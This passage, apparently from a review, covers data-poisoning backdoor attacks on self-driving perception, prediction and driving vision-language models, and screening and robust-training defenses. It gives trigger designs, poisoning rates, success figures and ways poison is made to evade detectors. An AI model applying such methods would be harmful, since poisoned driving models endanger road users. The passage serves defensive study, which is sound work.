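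The lane-shifting attack can work with much less than 10% of the data poisoned. According to the supplement to *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, it reached 64% on LaneATT and 68% on RESA with 1% poisoned, compared with 74% and 77% with 10% poisoned. The supplement equates 1% with 177 images, which implies that only about a fifth of CULane's 88,000 training images were used.

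The attack was weaker on real roads but still worked. Liao and colleagues photographed cones at four closed-road sites by day and night, and the lane-shifting attack on LaneATT had an ASR of 57% on 100 images. Artificial rain, blur or occlusion lowered this to 45–49%. The ASR was 62% on 50 images with real mud. Trigger size had a larger effect. In digital tests, the ASR was 74% with a mud patch of 40 by 40 pixels but only 32% with one of 10 by 10 pixels, so a distant trigger may do little until the car gets close. In these tests, the detector processed photographs and did not steer a car.

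Both teams tried simple repairs on the finished models, with poor results. Han and colleagues pruned neurons that were rarely active, which sharply reduced both the backdoor's effect and accuracy on clean images. Liao and colleagues retrained a backdoored model on clean data for 50 epochs (passes through the data), which only reduced the ASR from 74% to 64%. Pruning 400 of the 512 neurons in one layer reduced the ASR to 16%, but clean accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. Data screening did no better in the one test they ran, in which a general-purpose vision-language model looked for anomalies in 100 poisoned images and flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

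### LiDAR

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and records a point in space wherever one bounces back, along with the strength of the reflection. A detector uses the resulting point cloud to place three-dimensional boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

A trigger for LiDAR has to reflect laser light predictably, but many triggers are designed digitally without accounting for this. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues therefore start from the material in *MOBA* (2026). Their trigger is an 8-by-12-inch metal plate, coated with titanium dioxide paint and disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window. The paint scatters light in many directions, so the reflection stays strong at different angles. The materials cost less than $10.

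The attacker in this study poisons a public dataset and relabels cars with the plate, giving them boxes that are too small or no boxes. The attacker knows the laser's wavelength but nothing about the model. The researchers poisoned KITTI, a standard driving dataset, with simulated plates, then tested the trained models on about 500 recordings of a real car with a real plate. They report an attack success rate of 90% to 94% on three LiDAR detectors, with a detection score of about 90% on clean data. *MOBA* (2025), the longer version of the paper, describes the attack as highly effective even at low poisoning rates.

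Those rates come from the shrinking attack, where the paper defines ASR as the proportion by which the box shrinks, so they don't mean that the car disappeared nine times out of ten. In a separate test of disappearance on one detector, 95% of the boxes vanished. The special paint helped a great deal but wasn't essential. On a model that combines camera and LiDAR data, the painted plate reached 96%, copper 78% and plain white paper 46%.

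Adding a second sensor does not necessarily protect a model from poisoned data. Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned only the LiDAR half of the combined model's training data and left the camera images unchanged, yet the attack worked as well as it did on LiDAR alone. This is probably because the two sensors shared one label, so when the label was false, the model learned the false answer even though the camera image clearly showed the car. A separate camera detector, trained on labels from another source, would not have learned this and could still detect the car.

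Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, describe a much weaker attacker, who can't touch the labels and only needs to get an object into scenes that data-collection cars record. This resembles the billboard attack on traffic lights. In the experiment they inserted the object digitally, as a ball of laser points attached to a car, in 16 of 3,260 training frames (0.5%). The label "car" stayed correct. After training, they put the same ball on pedestrians and cyclists, with these results on a detector called PointPillars:

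| Trigger | Reported as a car | Not detected at all | Change in clean detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ball of points | 42% | 58% | −7.7 points |
| Ball with optimized points | 73% | 26% | −6.1 points |

The 73% is striking for 16 correctly labeled frames, but the random ball leaves its cause unclear. Parsons and Li optimized the points so that a model trained on clean data would detect a car there, and the ball, about two meters across, might well confuse a model that had never seen poisoned data. Both rows of the table come from poisoned models, so the comparison shows the effect of the optimization but not of the poisoning. Testing an unpoisoned model with the same ball would settle this.

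Parsons and Li's explanation for the drop in clean performance has a similar problem. They attribute the drop to the brief extra training rather than the poison, because the random-ball model's performance also dropped. But that model was poisoned too. A developer who knew the original score of 63.6 would probably notice a loss of six points, whatever the cause.

Several other details make the attack look less practical on real roads. A box counted as a car even if its confidence was only 0.1. On a second detector, the optimized ball produced cars less often than the random one at that threshold (48% against 57%), even with 10% of the data poisoned and looser scoring. It did better only when the researchers required a confidence of 0.5 (26% against 8%). Success on PointPillars was also low for balls with a radius of 0.9 meters or less. The paper proposes mounting a device on a bicycle to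 hide the cyclist from the detector, but that device is only 0.4 meters across and nobody has built it yet.

Parsons and Li discuss two points at which a defender could step in. The first is during data preparation. Statistical screening usually looks for samples whose internal features stand out, but it was designed for one label and one set of features per image. A driving scene contains many objects, and the harmless ones dilute the signal. A team could search for small, very bright clusters of points, but reflective traffic signs produce those too.

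A second time to defend is while the car is driving, when software could remove suspicious LiDAR points before detection. However, a distant pedestrian may appear as only a few points, so aggressive cleaning could remove the pedestrian too. These arguments are reasonable, but Parsons and Li did not test any defense, so their study explains why existing methods might fail on LiDAR without showing that they do.

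### Predicting what other cars will do

The trigger can also be a maneuver. Prediction models use a map and the last few seconds of each nearby vehicle's movement to estimate its path over the next few seconds. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) describes an attack in which a car moves in a slightly unusual but physically possible way, and the backdoored model then predicts the wrong path for it, such as a turn toward the self-driving car.

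A false path that left the road would look odd in the training data, so the attacker bends the map's lanes in the poisoned samples until the path seems to follow them. The attacker needs access to the training data but doesn't need to know the victim's model, because they can design the poison using a different one.

With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 74% to 93% of triggered samples, depending on the models and the error measure. An attack counted as successful if the backdoored model's error was at least one meter larger than a clean model's error on the same triggered input. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues chose one meter because a car 1.7 meters wide has about that much room on each side in a 3.7-meter lane. This comparison with a clean model, which the LiDAR study lacks, shows that the extra error comes from the poison.

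The effect on normal driving varied a lot. For HiVT, the most accurate of the models tested on the Argoverse dataset, poisoning raised the average error on ordinary scenes from 0.66 to 0.75 meters at best, and the error rose to 3.67 meters when the trigger was present. For another model, one choice of stand-in raised the error on ordinary scenes from 0.95 to 2.09 meters. Any team that knew roughly what error to expect would investigate that increase. An attacker who can't test the victim's model can't know which of these outcomes they will get.

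This study includes one of the few training-time defenses tried on a driving backdoor. The researchers clipped unusually large weight updates and added noise to them. Attack success fell only from 91% to 89% on one model and from 79% to 74% on another, and ordinary predictions got slightly worse.

### Language models and world models

Some experimental driving systems include a vision-language model, which takes camera images and a written question as input and responds in text. The model might explain what the car ahead is doing or suggest a maneuver, and poisoned training data can change these responses.

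*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to delay the model's answer rather than make it wrong. The trigger is a faint reflection over the front camera image, like one on a windshield. In the poisoned samples, the correct answer follows a long, irrelevant introduction, such as an announcement that the model will first tell a funny story.

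At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate stayed below 3%. At 10% it ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the introduction, and at 20% it rose to between 61% and 71%. The results for two introductions are identical at three of the four poisoning rates, which suggests the researchers did not measure them separately.

In one example, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words when the reflection was present. The backdoor was active on only 28% of those images, so the affected answers must have been longer than 229 words on average. If a model writes 50 words per second, 52 extra words take about a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 meters in that time. The delay matters only if the car waits for the answer before it brakes, and the experiment did not involve a car. Limiting answer length would remove most of the delay, and Liu and colleagues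 suggest watching for unusually long answers.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by graffiti combined with a question in Chinese, although the model had learned about driving mainly from English questions. On the larger of two models, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average across poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. At 10%, it succeeded every time on both models.

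| Trigger | Average ASR, smaller model | Average ASR, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and Chinese question | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Chinese question only | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Graffiti only | 30.0% | 11.7% |

The attack's success depends almost entirely on the language of the question. A person with a spray can controls the wall but not the language of the questions the car's software sends, so the relevant numbers for that person are in the last row. The test was probably small, because every success rate at a single poisoning rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 test cases. Wang and colleagues also choose how to fine-tune the model, which a data supplier can't do, and they tested the attack only on stored images.

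Poisoning raised one measure of the larger model's text quality on clean questions from 57.1 to an average of 63.6, while two others fell slightly. A developer who watches for a drop in quality could mistake the poisoned dataset for an improvement.

World models are a newer target. They predict the next scenes the car's sensors will record, often for several possible actions, so that a planner can compare the outcomes before it acts. BadDreamer, from June 2026, extends backdoor attacks to these models. Poisoned recordings could be especially hard to catch because a world model learns from what happens next in the recording, so there may be no human label for a second annotator to check. Errors can also build up, since many world models base later predictions on their earlier ones.

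### From a fooled model to a crash

None of these success rates is a crash rate, and they don't even measure the same thing.

| Study | Poisoning rate | What the main result measures | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 0.6–2.8% | Angle between correct and detected direction | Two real vehicles |
| Liao and colleagues | 1–15% | Lane points near the attacker's target, or lanes removed | Photographs of real roads |
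| Chaturvedi and colleagues | A small subset | How much a box shrinks, or whether it vanishes | Real sensor recordings |
| Parsons and Li | 0.5% in the main test | Person not detected, and a car reported within 3 meters | Digital |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | 5–50% | At least 1 meter of extra prediction error | Digital |
| Liu and colleagues | 5–20% | Irrelevant introduction in the answer | Digital |
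| Wang and colleagues | 2.5–10% | Planted text in the answer | Digital |

An error causes a crash only if it lasts long enough to matter, the planner acts on it, the other sensors and emergency braking fail to correct it, and something is in the way. A lane error of 20 degrees does not necessarily cause a crash, because a car can't turn 20 degrees instantly and the detector produces a new result many times per second. If the car did drive 20 degrees off course at 36 km/h, it would move sideways at 3.4 meters per second and use up its one meter of room in about 0.3 seconds.

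Suppose a trigger fools the detector in 60% of frames, and the car leaves its lane only after ten wrong frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, this would happen in about 0.6% of ten-frame stretches. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so their errors tend to occur together, and the real figure could be close to 60%. The published success rates would be the same in both cases. Measuring the real figure requires a test in which the model's output steers the car and changes what the sensors record next.

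The danger also depends on the type of error. If a detector reports a pedestrian as a car, the planner will still try to avoid them, although it may mispredict how they will move. Failing to detect the pedestrian at all is far more dangerous, so the 26% of people who disappeared in the LiDAR experiment are more worrying than the headline figure of 73%. A false prediction that a neighboring car will cut in may cause only needless braking, which is dangerous mainly if someone is following closely.

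An attack can still do harm if each car is unlikely to crash, because many cars may pass a trigger beside a busy road. If 1,000 cars with the same backdoored model pass it every day and each has a 0.1% chance of crashing, there will be about one crash a day on average.

The poisoning rates need the same scrutiny. An annotation vendor that handles a whole dataset could alter 10% of it, but would struggle to hide visible changes. If one answer in ten starts with a funny story, a customer who reads 50 random answers has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one. The prediction attack alters the maps in 5% of the Argoverse training set, or about 10,000 driving sequences, and anyone with an independent map of the same streets could check them. Studies that rely on such rates show that a model can learn the behavior, but they provide much less evidence about whether a supplier could get the data past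 a careful customer.

Attacks that need little poisoned data deserve more concern. Twenty mislabeled lane images were enough to turn the detected lanes by 16 to 25 degrees, and a customer who checked 50 random images would have a 24% chance of including at least one of them. In the LiDAR experiment, the same check would have about a 22% chance of including one of the 16 poisoned frames, and even then the label would look right.

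## Screening the data before training

A person who spot-checks a driving dataset will probably miss a few dozen poisoned frames, especially if the labels are correct. Data screening uses a program to examine every sample. Most methods look for samples that get odd responses from a trial model, which the team trains on the suspect data and then discards. Letting this model learn the backdoor does no harm and often helps the screening, because a model that has learned a trigger responds to it strongly.

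### Two groups under one label

The two methods that later papers most often use as baselines both date from November 2018 and rest on the same observation. A backdoored model may label an image "speed limit" because it detects a speed-limit sign or because it detects a sticker. These two cases produce different features, the numbers that a late layer of the model computes for each image before the final scores.

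Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, take the features of all images with one label, compress them to ten numbers per image and split the images into two groups with a standard clustering program. The program returns two groups even when the class is clean, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues offer three tests:

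- **Size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30. In a poisoned class, the smaller group is usually about as large as the poisoned share.
- **Separation.** A standard measure, the silhouette score, tends to be higher when the class contains poison.
- **Reclassification.** The developer trains another model without the suspect group and asks it to label that group. If it labels most of the "speed limit" images as stop signs, the original labels are probably false. This test worked best but costs another training run.

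The method separated poisoned from clean images without error on traffic signs cropped from driving video, where the trigger was a Post-it note on stop signs. But at least 15% of the attacked class was poisoned, because the model did not learn the backdoor at 10% or less. This made the test easy compared with detecting attacks that need only a few dozen poisoned images.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a six-step procedure that gives each image a score instead of sorting images into groups.

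1. Train a trial model on the whole dataset.
2. For each class, extract the features R(xᵢ) of every image xᵢ and compute their average, R̄.
3. Find v, the direction in which the features of that class vary most.
4. Score every image by how far it lies from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the most poisoned images the team thinks the class could contain.
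6. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.

The score in step 4 is:

**outlier score of image i = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²**

Poisoned images share the trigger. If its signal is strong enough, it accounts for much of the variation in the class, so v, the direction of greatest variation, points toward the poisoned images and they get the highest scores.

Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for this to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose neither the clean nor the poisoned features have a standard deviation above σ in any direction. Removal is then reliable if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. The averages must therefore be farther apart when the attacker uses less poison, about 7.7σ at 10% poison and 24.5σ at 1%, for the guarantee to hold. The method can still succeed when the condition isn't met.

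Screening can work without removing every poisoned image. Experiments on CIFAR-10 added 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In the worst case reported, 57 of the 250 survived the screening, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

This screening also removes clean data. The team doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so it removes images from all of them. If it allows for 500 poisoned images per class, it discards 750 from each of ten classes, for a total of 7,500 images removed to catch 500 poisoned ones.

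Later tests were less favorable. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the class under attack contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned with no visible trigger. Spectral signatures found none of the 100 in most tests, even though the researchers specified which class to search. Khaddaj and colleagues compared both 2018 methods with one of their own. The table shows accuracy on triggered images after screening and retraining, so higher is better.

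| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defense | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Method of Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Clean-label, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

Activation clustering had almost no effect on the dirty-label attacks, the kind it was built to stop. Spectral signatures also failed against them, though Tran and colleagues had used the method to defeat similar attacks on the same dataset. Results that depend this much on the setup are a reason to test a screening method on one's own data, after adding harmless poisoned examples, before relying on it.

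### Following each sample through training

Some newer methods record each sample's loss after every pass through the data, so thirty passes give a curve of thirty numbers per sample. A model usually learns poisoned samples at a different pace from clean ones, which makes their curves look different.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, apply this to data poisoned by several attackers who don't know of one another, which is likely when data is crowd-sourced. They planted up to seven backdoors in one dataset. The models learned all of them, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The attacks were sometimes more effective together. On German traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger worked 1% of the time alone and over 90% of the time alongside the others.

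Older defenses performed poorly on this mixture, likely in part because they are built to find a single anomaly. Activation clustering splits a class into two groups, and spectral signatures measure one direction per class, so both can miss a second trigger aimed at the same class.

Alex and colleagues propose BaDLoss, a defense that needs 250 samples known to be clean. It compares the loss curve of every other sample with the 50 most similar curves from the clean samples, and the team training the model removes the 40% of samples whose curves are farthest from them. This catches poison that the model learns either unusually fast or unusually slowly. Both kinds occur, and one attack produced higher losses than clean data for the first ten passes and lower losses afterward.

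With all the attacks present, the average attack success rate (ASR) after BaDLoss was 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on the traffic signs, compared with 63.4% and 74.8% across the older defenses. Those older averages include some weak defenses, but even the best older ones let three attacks through completely. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and only 0.28% of them poisoned, BaDLoss cut the average ASR from 88.6% to 15.6%.

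Discarding 40% of the data considerably reduces clean accuracy, though, especially when there is only one attacker. In that case, average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. On traffic signs it fell from 97.6% to 94.7%, and the attacks still succeeded 32.7% of the time on average. A team that expects little poison can discard less, but it has to guess how much to discard.

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, NDSS 2025) presents TellTale, a method designed for data curators, the companies that collect samples from many contributors and sell the resulting datasets to model developers. A curator would screen a dataset once, before any customer trains on it.

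TellTale also starts from loss curves, but it examines their spectrum, meaning how much of each curve's movement is slow drift and how much is rapid fluctuation. Gao and colleagues report that poisoned and clean samples have different spectra even when their loss curves look alike. The method then groups the samples without needing a trusted clean set. It found at least 95.5% of poisoned samples in every test and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones. According to slides for *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data*, it can handle poisoning rates as low as 0.05%.

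Those are the best figures of any method here. TellTale also works on regression, where the model predicts numbers. This is an advantage for driving, because lane detectors and prediction models output positions rather than classes, and activation clustering and spectral signatures need a class label for each sample. The main criticism, made by a competing team in *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024), is that TellTale's tests concentrate on attacks with a single target class.

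### Working from a few known samples, or none

BaDLoss needs 250 clean samples, and a team that bought all its data may not have them. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) presents Meta-Sift, which can supply them by selecting samples that are almost certainly clean and leaving the rest undecided. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned samples, however the attacker made them. The selection takes two passes through the data and a few minutes. Meta-Sift can confidently select about 5% of a dataset, which would be 50,000 frames out of a million.

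The trusted clean set has to be selected very accurately, because defenses that rely on it can fail if it contains any poisoned data. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite tests in which one detector did worse than random guessing when just one of its 100 "clean" images was poisoned. They also cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images when the attacker had altered the picture but left the label correct. So having people check a few hundred frames doesn't produce a trustworthy clean set.

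SAGE uses known poisoned examples to find others. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, the defender starts with 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on other data, measures how similar each training image is to these 22. The defender then takes a weighted vote over the verified images' labels, "clean" or "poisoned", giving more weight to those more similar to the training image, and removes the training image if "poisoned" gets at least half the weight.

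Against attacks that use no trigger and only make the model misclassify one chosen picture, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and removed no more than 2% of the dataset. In one of these tests, SAGE and a coreset method, which trains on a selected part of the data, both reached an ASR of 5%, but SAGE discarded about 900 images and the coreset method about 20,000. SAGE did less well against four clean-label backdoors, cutting the ASR from 91% to 13% for one and from 90–94% to 27–46% for the other three.

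A team will rarely have two confirmed poisoned frames at the start. It might have them after an incident, or after an audit traces false labels to one worker. It could then use SAGE to look for more poisoned frames. Screening 50,000 images took four minutes. The verified clean images should cover every class. When they were balanced across classes, SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean images, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random.

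FLARE needs no verified samples. Hou and colleagues built it because many screening methods assume that a model learns a backdoor more easily than real features. They show that this assumption holds when every triggered image gets the same false label, but fails when the false label depends on the true class or is random, as in the version of the stop-sign attack that assigns each sign to a random wrong class. In those cases, the model learns the backdoor slowly, and the poisoned images don't stand out early in training.

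FLARE therefore collects unusually high or low values from all the hidden layers of the trial model and uses them to split the dataset into two groups. It removes the more compact group, since poisoned samples share a trigger and should resemble one another. Hou and colleagues report that FLARE works against 22 attacks. When Han, Atefi and colleagues tested it on four clean-label backdoors, it cut the ASR to 10% or less, but the retrained models' accuracy on clean images fell from about 95% to between 46% and 55%, which is too low for use in a car.

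### What a filter misses and what it throws away

Suppose a team has 1,000,000 frames, 5,000 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 95% of the poisoned frames and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Clean | Poisoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 995,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 49,750 | 4,750 | 54,500 |
| Kept | 945,250 | 250 | 945,500 |

The poisoning rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.026%. Whether that is low enough depends on the attack. In the spectral signatures experiment, the backdoor failed with 57 poisoned images left, but the face recognition backdoor triggered by black-framed glasses needed a poisoning rate of only about 0.01%. The surviving poisoned frames are also the ones hardest to distinguish from clean data, so if the attacker planted two backdoors, all 250 could belong to the better hidden one.

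Only one in 11 of the removed frames is poisoned, even though the filter is fairly accurate. There are 199 clean frames for every poisoned one, so even a small error rate causes many false alarms. At the rates reported for TellTale, the team would miss about 224 poisoned frames and remove only about 6,070 clean ones. Reducing false alarms matters much more here than catching slightly more poisoned frames.

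Filters remove frames that look unusual, so losing 5% of the clean frames to a filter can do more harm than losing 5% at random, which would hardly matter. In driving, the unusual frames are often the valuable ones, such as a child running out between parked cars, a truck on its side, or an ambulance on the wrong side of the road. Suppose 1,000 of the clean frames show emergencies like these. If the filter flags half of them, the team loses 500, compared with about 50 in a random 5% loss. Average accuracy on a test set would barely change, since emergencies are rare there too, but the model would be worse at handling emergencies, where mistakes can kill people.

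Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss is more likely to flag samples from small classes, because a model's loss on them is less stable. They suggest including a minimum number of trusted samples from each class. For a driving team, that would mean including samples of emergencies in the trusted set, ideally from its own cars.

The team can also review flagged frames before deleting them. At ten seconds each, 54,500 frames take about 150 hours, which is affordable for a carmaker. Reviewers can reliably judge whether a frame shows a rare event that the model needs to learn. This is easier than spotting the poison by eye, which they shouldn't attempt, given how badly the professional annotators did. The team can then keep a rare-event frame if it comes from a trusted source, or replace it with a similar scene it records or stages itself.

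Reviewing flagged frames together reveals more than reviewing them one at a time. Chen and colleagues tiled a suspect group of images labeled "speed limit" into one mosaic, and the stop signs with Post-it notes were obvious. Provenance records help too. If one contributor supplied 2% of the dataset but 30% of the flagged frames, the team should examine everything from that contributor, including frames that passed the filter.

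### Poison made to blend in

Attackers who know how a screening method works can try to evade it. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether poisoned samples have to form a separate group in a model's features. They designed two attacks on CIFAR-10 that discourage the model from treating the trigger as one overwhelming signal. The attacker controls only a small part of the data and has no influence on training.

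One study tested four screening methods that rely on poisoned and clean data forming separate groups. The strongest, SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, removed at least 96% of the poison in six ordinary attacks and lost only 0.2% of the clean data. Against two new attacks, none of the four removed more than 13% of the poison, and most removed none. After screening and retraining, one of the new attacks still succeeded 62–78% of the time and the other 93–98%.

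This is strong evidence against relying on activation clustering or spectral signatures alone, but the disguise has limits. It worked with 150 mislabeled samples and weakened considerably with 1,000, because a pattern that common is hard to hide. It also lowered the ASR of one attack from 89% to 76.5%, before any screening. When Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which samples were poisoned, they could still see a difference between the groups' features, so a better detector might find it.

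A defender can also check loss curves and hidden layers, and poison that one check misses may show up in another. But none of these checks is safe from an attacker who adapts to it. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could tune poison until its loss curves match those of clean data, although this would require repeatedly training a stand-in model. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) shows that, for models that predict future scenes, the more weight the attacker puts on staying close to normal data, the harder it is to filter out the poison by its deviation.

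### Whether a trigger differs from any other feature

Khaddaj and colleagues make the more basic objection that if a trigger is just one more feature in the data, a filter has no way to distinguish it from the others. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball", and an attacker could exploit that without having touched the training set. It is hard to say why a filter should flag hats that somebody pasted onto cats but not the tennis balls.

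*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) supports this with a test of activation clustering on natural backdoors, which are triggers that work on models trained without poisoned data. The scores for sets with and without triggered images overlapped, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than those with triggered images.

Each screening method therefore fails when its own assumption about the poison or the data is false.

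| Method | What it assumes | Verified samples it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Poisoned samples stand apart from the rest of their class | None |
| BaDLoss | The model learns poisoned samples at an unusual pace | 250 clean |
| TellTale | The loss curves of poisoned samples have a distinct spectrum | None |
| Meta-Sift | A model trained on clean data has a high loss on poison | None |
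| SAGE | Undiscovered poison resembles poison already found | 20 clean and 2 poisoned |
| FLARE | Poisoned samples are more alike than clean ones | None |

Khaddaj and colleagues answer their own objection by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which each additional training example changes the model's output most. An attacker could violate this assumption only by using a weaker trigger. If some natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, so the defender has reason to worry about it anyway.

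One screening method estimates how much each training image affects the model's answer on every other image, then removes the 10% of images that most consistently reinforce one another. It restored accuracy on triggered images to at least 83% in all eight tests. However, the estimates came from training 100,000 models for each test, which is infeasible for a driving network. An older method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better in six of the eight tests and clearly worse in one.

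The strongest-feature assumption also makes it hard to tell triggers from some legitimate features in driving data. Flashing blue lights appear in few frames and should change a car's behavior completely, so they are rare and strong, like a trigger. No statistic computed from the data alone can distinguish the two. A person who knows how traffic works can, because they know that blue lights should make a car give way, while two traffic cones in the next lane should not make it detect a bend in the road that isn't there.

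## Training so that the backdoor is not learned

Even a good filter lets some poisoned frames through, and a few dozen can be enough to plant a backdoor. Robust training aims to produce a final model without the attacker's rule even when the training data contains poisoned frames. Most of these methods need no trusted clean set.

The experiments in this section used classifiers, mostly on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and subsets of ImageNet. None of them used a lane detector, a LiDAR detector or a prediction model.

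### Learning the backdoor in order to unlearn it

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) asked whether a developer can train a clean model directly on poisoned data. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the loss. The loss always fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell fastest for the stronger attacks. They argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn needs far more poisoned samples to work.

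Deleting every sample with a low loss early in training isn't enough, because some poisoned samples still have a high loss at that point and some attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. After about 20 passes over the training data, many clean samples have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore lets the model learn the backdoor, isolates a few samples that are almost certainly poisoned, and uses them to remove the backdoor.

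For the first 20 of 100 passes, the training program uses a modified loss. Here ℓ is the ordinary loss on one sample and γ is a threshold, which the researchers set to 0.5:

**isolation loss = average over all samples of sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ**

The program lowers a sample's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but raises it when it falls below 0.5 by reversing the sign of the loss function. The loss on clean samples stays near 0.5, but the model learns poisoned samples so quickly that their loss drops well below it. The program then isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets-style trigger, all of the isolated samples were poisoned, compared with only 26% without this change to the loss function.

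Next come 60 passes of ordinary training on the whole dataset, to recover accuracy. The last 20 passes use a second formula:

**unlearning loss = average loss on the other samples − average loss on the isolated samples**

Because of the minus sign, the program makes the model worse at giving the isolated samples their labels.

This last step is necessary because deleting the isolated samples can leave most of the poisoned ones in the training set. Suppose 2,500 of 50,000 samples are poisoned, and the program isolates the 500 most suspicious with 90% precision, catching 450 poisoned samples and 50 clean ones. Deleting all 500 would leave 2,050 poisoned samples among 49,500, so the poisoning rate would fall only from 5% to 4.1%. Many attacks need less than 1%. Li and colleagues ran this kind of test with 5,000 poisoned samples. After they removed 500 samples and retrained from scratch, the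 ASR was still 100%. When they used the same 500 for unlearning, it fell to 3.0%.

The few isolated samples can outweigh the rest because the formula averages the two groups separately. In the example, poisoned samples make up 90% of the isolated group but only 4.1% of the other group. If each sample has an equally strong effect before averaging, the isolated group weakens the backdoor about 22 times as strongly as the other group reinforces it. The model also uses the same rule for all the poisoned samples, so weakening it for 450 of them weakens it for the other 2,050. The drawback is that the model partly unlearns the 50 clean samples in the isolated group.

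Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. On traffic signs it cut the ASR from 99.4% to 7.3% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The ASR stayed higher when the trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image (16% on CIFAR-10), varied from image to image (18%) or combined ordinary image content (30%). The researchers did not test an adaptive attack. They noted that an attacker might try to keep the loss on poisoned samples high, but knew of no way to do this without controlling training.

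### Learning features before labels

A dirty-label attack works only if the model learns to connect a trigger with a false label. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) delay that connection by hiding the labels at first. Their method, usually called DBD, has three stages.

1. The model trains on the images alone. It learns to produce similar features for two randomly cropped and recolored copies of the same picture, and different features for different pictures. The heavy editing damages many triggers, and without labels nothing links a trigger to a class. A stop sign with a sticker therefore ends up near other stop signs.
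2. The team freezes those features and trains only the final layers, now with all the labels. A stickered stop sign labeled "speed limit" looks like an ordinary labeling mistake, so its loss stays high. The team marks the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as credible.
3. The whole model trains again, with labels for the credible half only. It still uses the other images, but guesses their labels as it goes.

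Huang and colleagues tested four attacks on CIFAR-10, and three of them also on an ImageNet subset, with 5% of the data poisoned (2.5% for the clean-label attack). The attack success rate (ASR) fell below 2% in every test. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by 2 to 3 points under the dirty-label attacks and by 3 to 5 points under the clean-label attack. The first stage was essential. When they learned the features with labels and kept the other stages, the ASR was at least 98%.

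The DBD paper also tests an adaptive attack, in which the attacker had the entire clean dataset, could change every pixel of the poisoned images, and designed a trigger to make those images cluster together even in training without labels. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against an undefended model and 1.0% against DBD. The paper suggests that a trigger tuned to one trained network may lose its effect when the defender trains another from a different random start.

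DBD is slow, because the first stage alone takes 1,000 passes. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) found that DBD took 12 to 39 times as long as ordinary training. That would be hard to justify for a large driving network that the team retrains often.

### A causal method and a planted backdoor

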